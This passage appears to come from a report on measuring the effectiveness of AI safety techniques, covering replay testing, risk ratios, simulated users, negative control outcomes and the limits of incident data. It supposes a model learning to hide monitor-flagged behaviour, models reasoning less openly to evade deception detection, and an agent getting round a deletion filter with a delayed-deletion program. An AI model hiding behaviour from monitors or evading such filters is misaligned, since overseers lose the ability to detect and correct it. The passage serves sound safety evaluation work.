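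The method also assumes that what happens in one run doesn't affect another. That is reasonable for separate simulations, but less so for agents that share a code repository, where one agent's deletion can break another's task. Randomising whole companies or teams would prevent most of this interference but leave fewer independent units.

*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) points out that when everyone gets a change on the same day, there is no comparison group, and advertising, press coverage and the season may change at the same time. Keeping some users on the old version for a long time is expensive, and many companies won't do it. Tribbia proposes comparing users of the same version who differ in how much of their work involves the tasks that improved. For a filter that checks only database commands, we could compare customers who use databases a lot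 with customers who rarely do.

The comparison should use each customer's mix of tasks from before the release, because customers may change what they do in response to it. On synthetic data with a known effect, Tribbia recovered 81 to 88 percent of the effect using the pre-release mix, but only 62 percent using the current mix. He studied how much people use a product, not safety, and synthetic data can't show whether the method's assumptions hold for real users.

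Replay works best when the harm is in a single response and the system doesn't need to act on anything outside the conversation. Running the same model on the same logged requests with and without a technique isolates that technique's effect. Suppose that, among 10,000 requests, 40 lead to harm both times, 80 only without the technique and 20 only with it. The risk ratio, R, is (40 + 20)/(40 + 80), or 0.5. The test of whether the technique made a difference uses only the 80 and the 20, since the other requests had the same outcome both times.

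The technique didn't necessarily cause the 20 changes from safe to harmful, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of whether reducing the computation a model uses makes its answers less safe, repeats the original condition to see how many judgements change by themselves. If a rerun without the technique also turned about 20 safe answers into harmful ones, ordinary variation would explain the 20 changes.

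Replay can also test whether the technique leaves the rate of control incidents unchanged. *SafeStart* sets a margin of 3 percentage points and tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. A non-significant difference isn't enough to show that the rate is unchanged, because a small test would nearly always produce one. Control incidents are so rare in our example that the margin would have to be far smaller, or set relative to their usual rate.

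Replaying an agent's work means simulating its tools, which leaves some things untested. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank simulates conversations with its AI customer service agents before release. Tools that would change an account return invented answers, so the simulation doesn't test delays, side effects or what the bank's systems store afterwards. Nubank uses the simulation to screen out bad versions, then evaluates the rest with real customers. A filter against unwanted deletions also needs a second stage of testing in real use, because deletions are side effects.

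Simulated users given the same description can become different people during the experiment, a less obvious problem that leaves the two groups mismatched. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had language models play users with a short description, such as a 30-year-old man, and talk to different versions of an AI agent. A model that gets technical exercise advice may start to play a serious athlete, while one with the same description in the other group plays someone less active.

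Researchers can use negative control outcomes to detect differences between the simulated users in the two groups. They ask the users about traits that no conversation could change, such as race. If the answers differ between the groups, the users differ too. Describing the users in more detail reduces these differences if the details are relevant to the experiment. But a trait that has little to do with how users respond can match in both groups even when the users differ in ways that affect the result.

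The paired comparison is still useful when customers have already chosen whether to use the technique, when withholding it would be wrong, or when an outside researcher can get incident counts but not access to the system.

### What no such data can show

The counts include only harms that someone observes. If people miss half of the target incidents in both groups, the omissions cancel out, but they don't if the technique changes what people notice. Suppose a company trains a model to avoid behaviour that a monitor flags, and the model instead learns to hide half of that behaviour. Recorded target incidents fall from 240 to 120 while control incidents stay at 200, so the training appears to be 50 percent effective although it has prevented nothing. A randomised trial would miss the hidden incidents too. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on a model's written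 reasoning revealing its intent, and that future models may reason less openly.

The data also can't measure protection against a harm that hasn't yet occurred. Extrapolating from milder cases is risky because effectiveness can vary with severity. Seat belts, for example, are most effective in crashes that are only just severe enough to kill. A filter that stops 60 percent of accidental deletions might stop all or none of the attempts by an agent deliberately trying to destroy a company's records.

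Finally, an estimate applies to the models and users in the data. Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts worked across a series of similar models, but they caution against treating this as evidence about a model with markedly new abilities or tools. For example, a more capable agent could get round our hypothetical filter by writing a program that deletes the files later, when someone else runs it.

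Seat belts don't change the objects that cars hit, but attackers adapt to a filter. When it blocks one prompt, they try others and share what works. The filter's effectiveness against them can fall within weeks even if the filter and the model stay the same, so a company has to keep measuring it.
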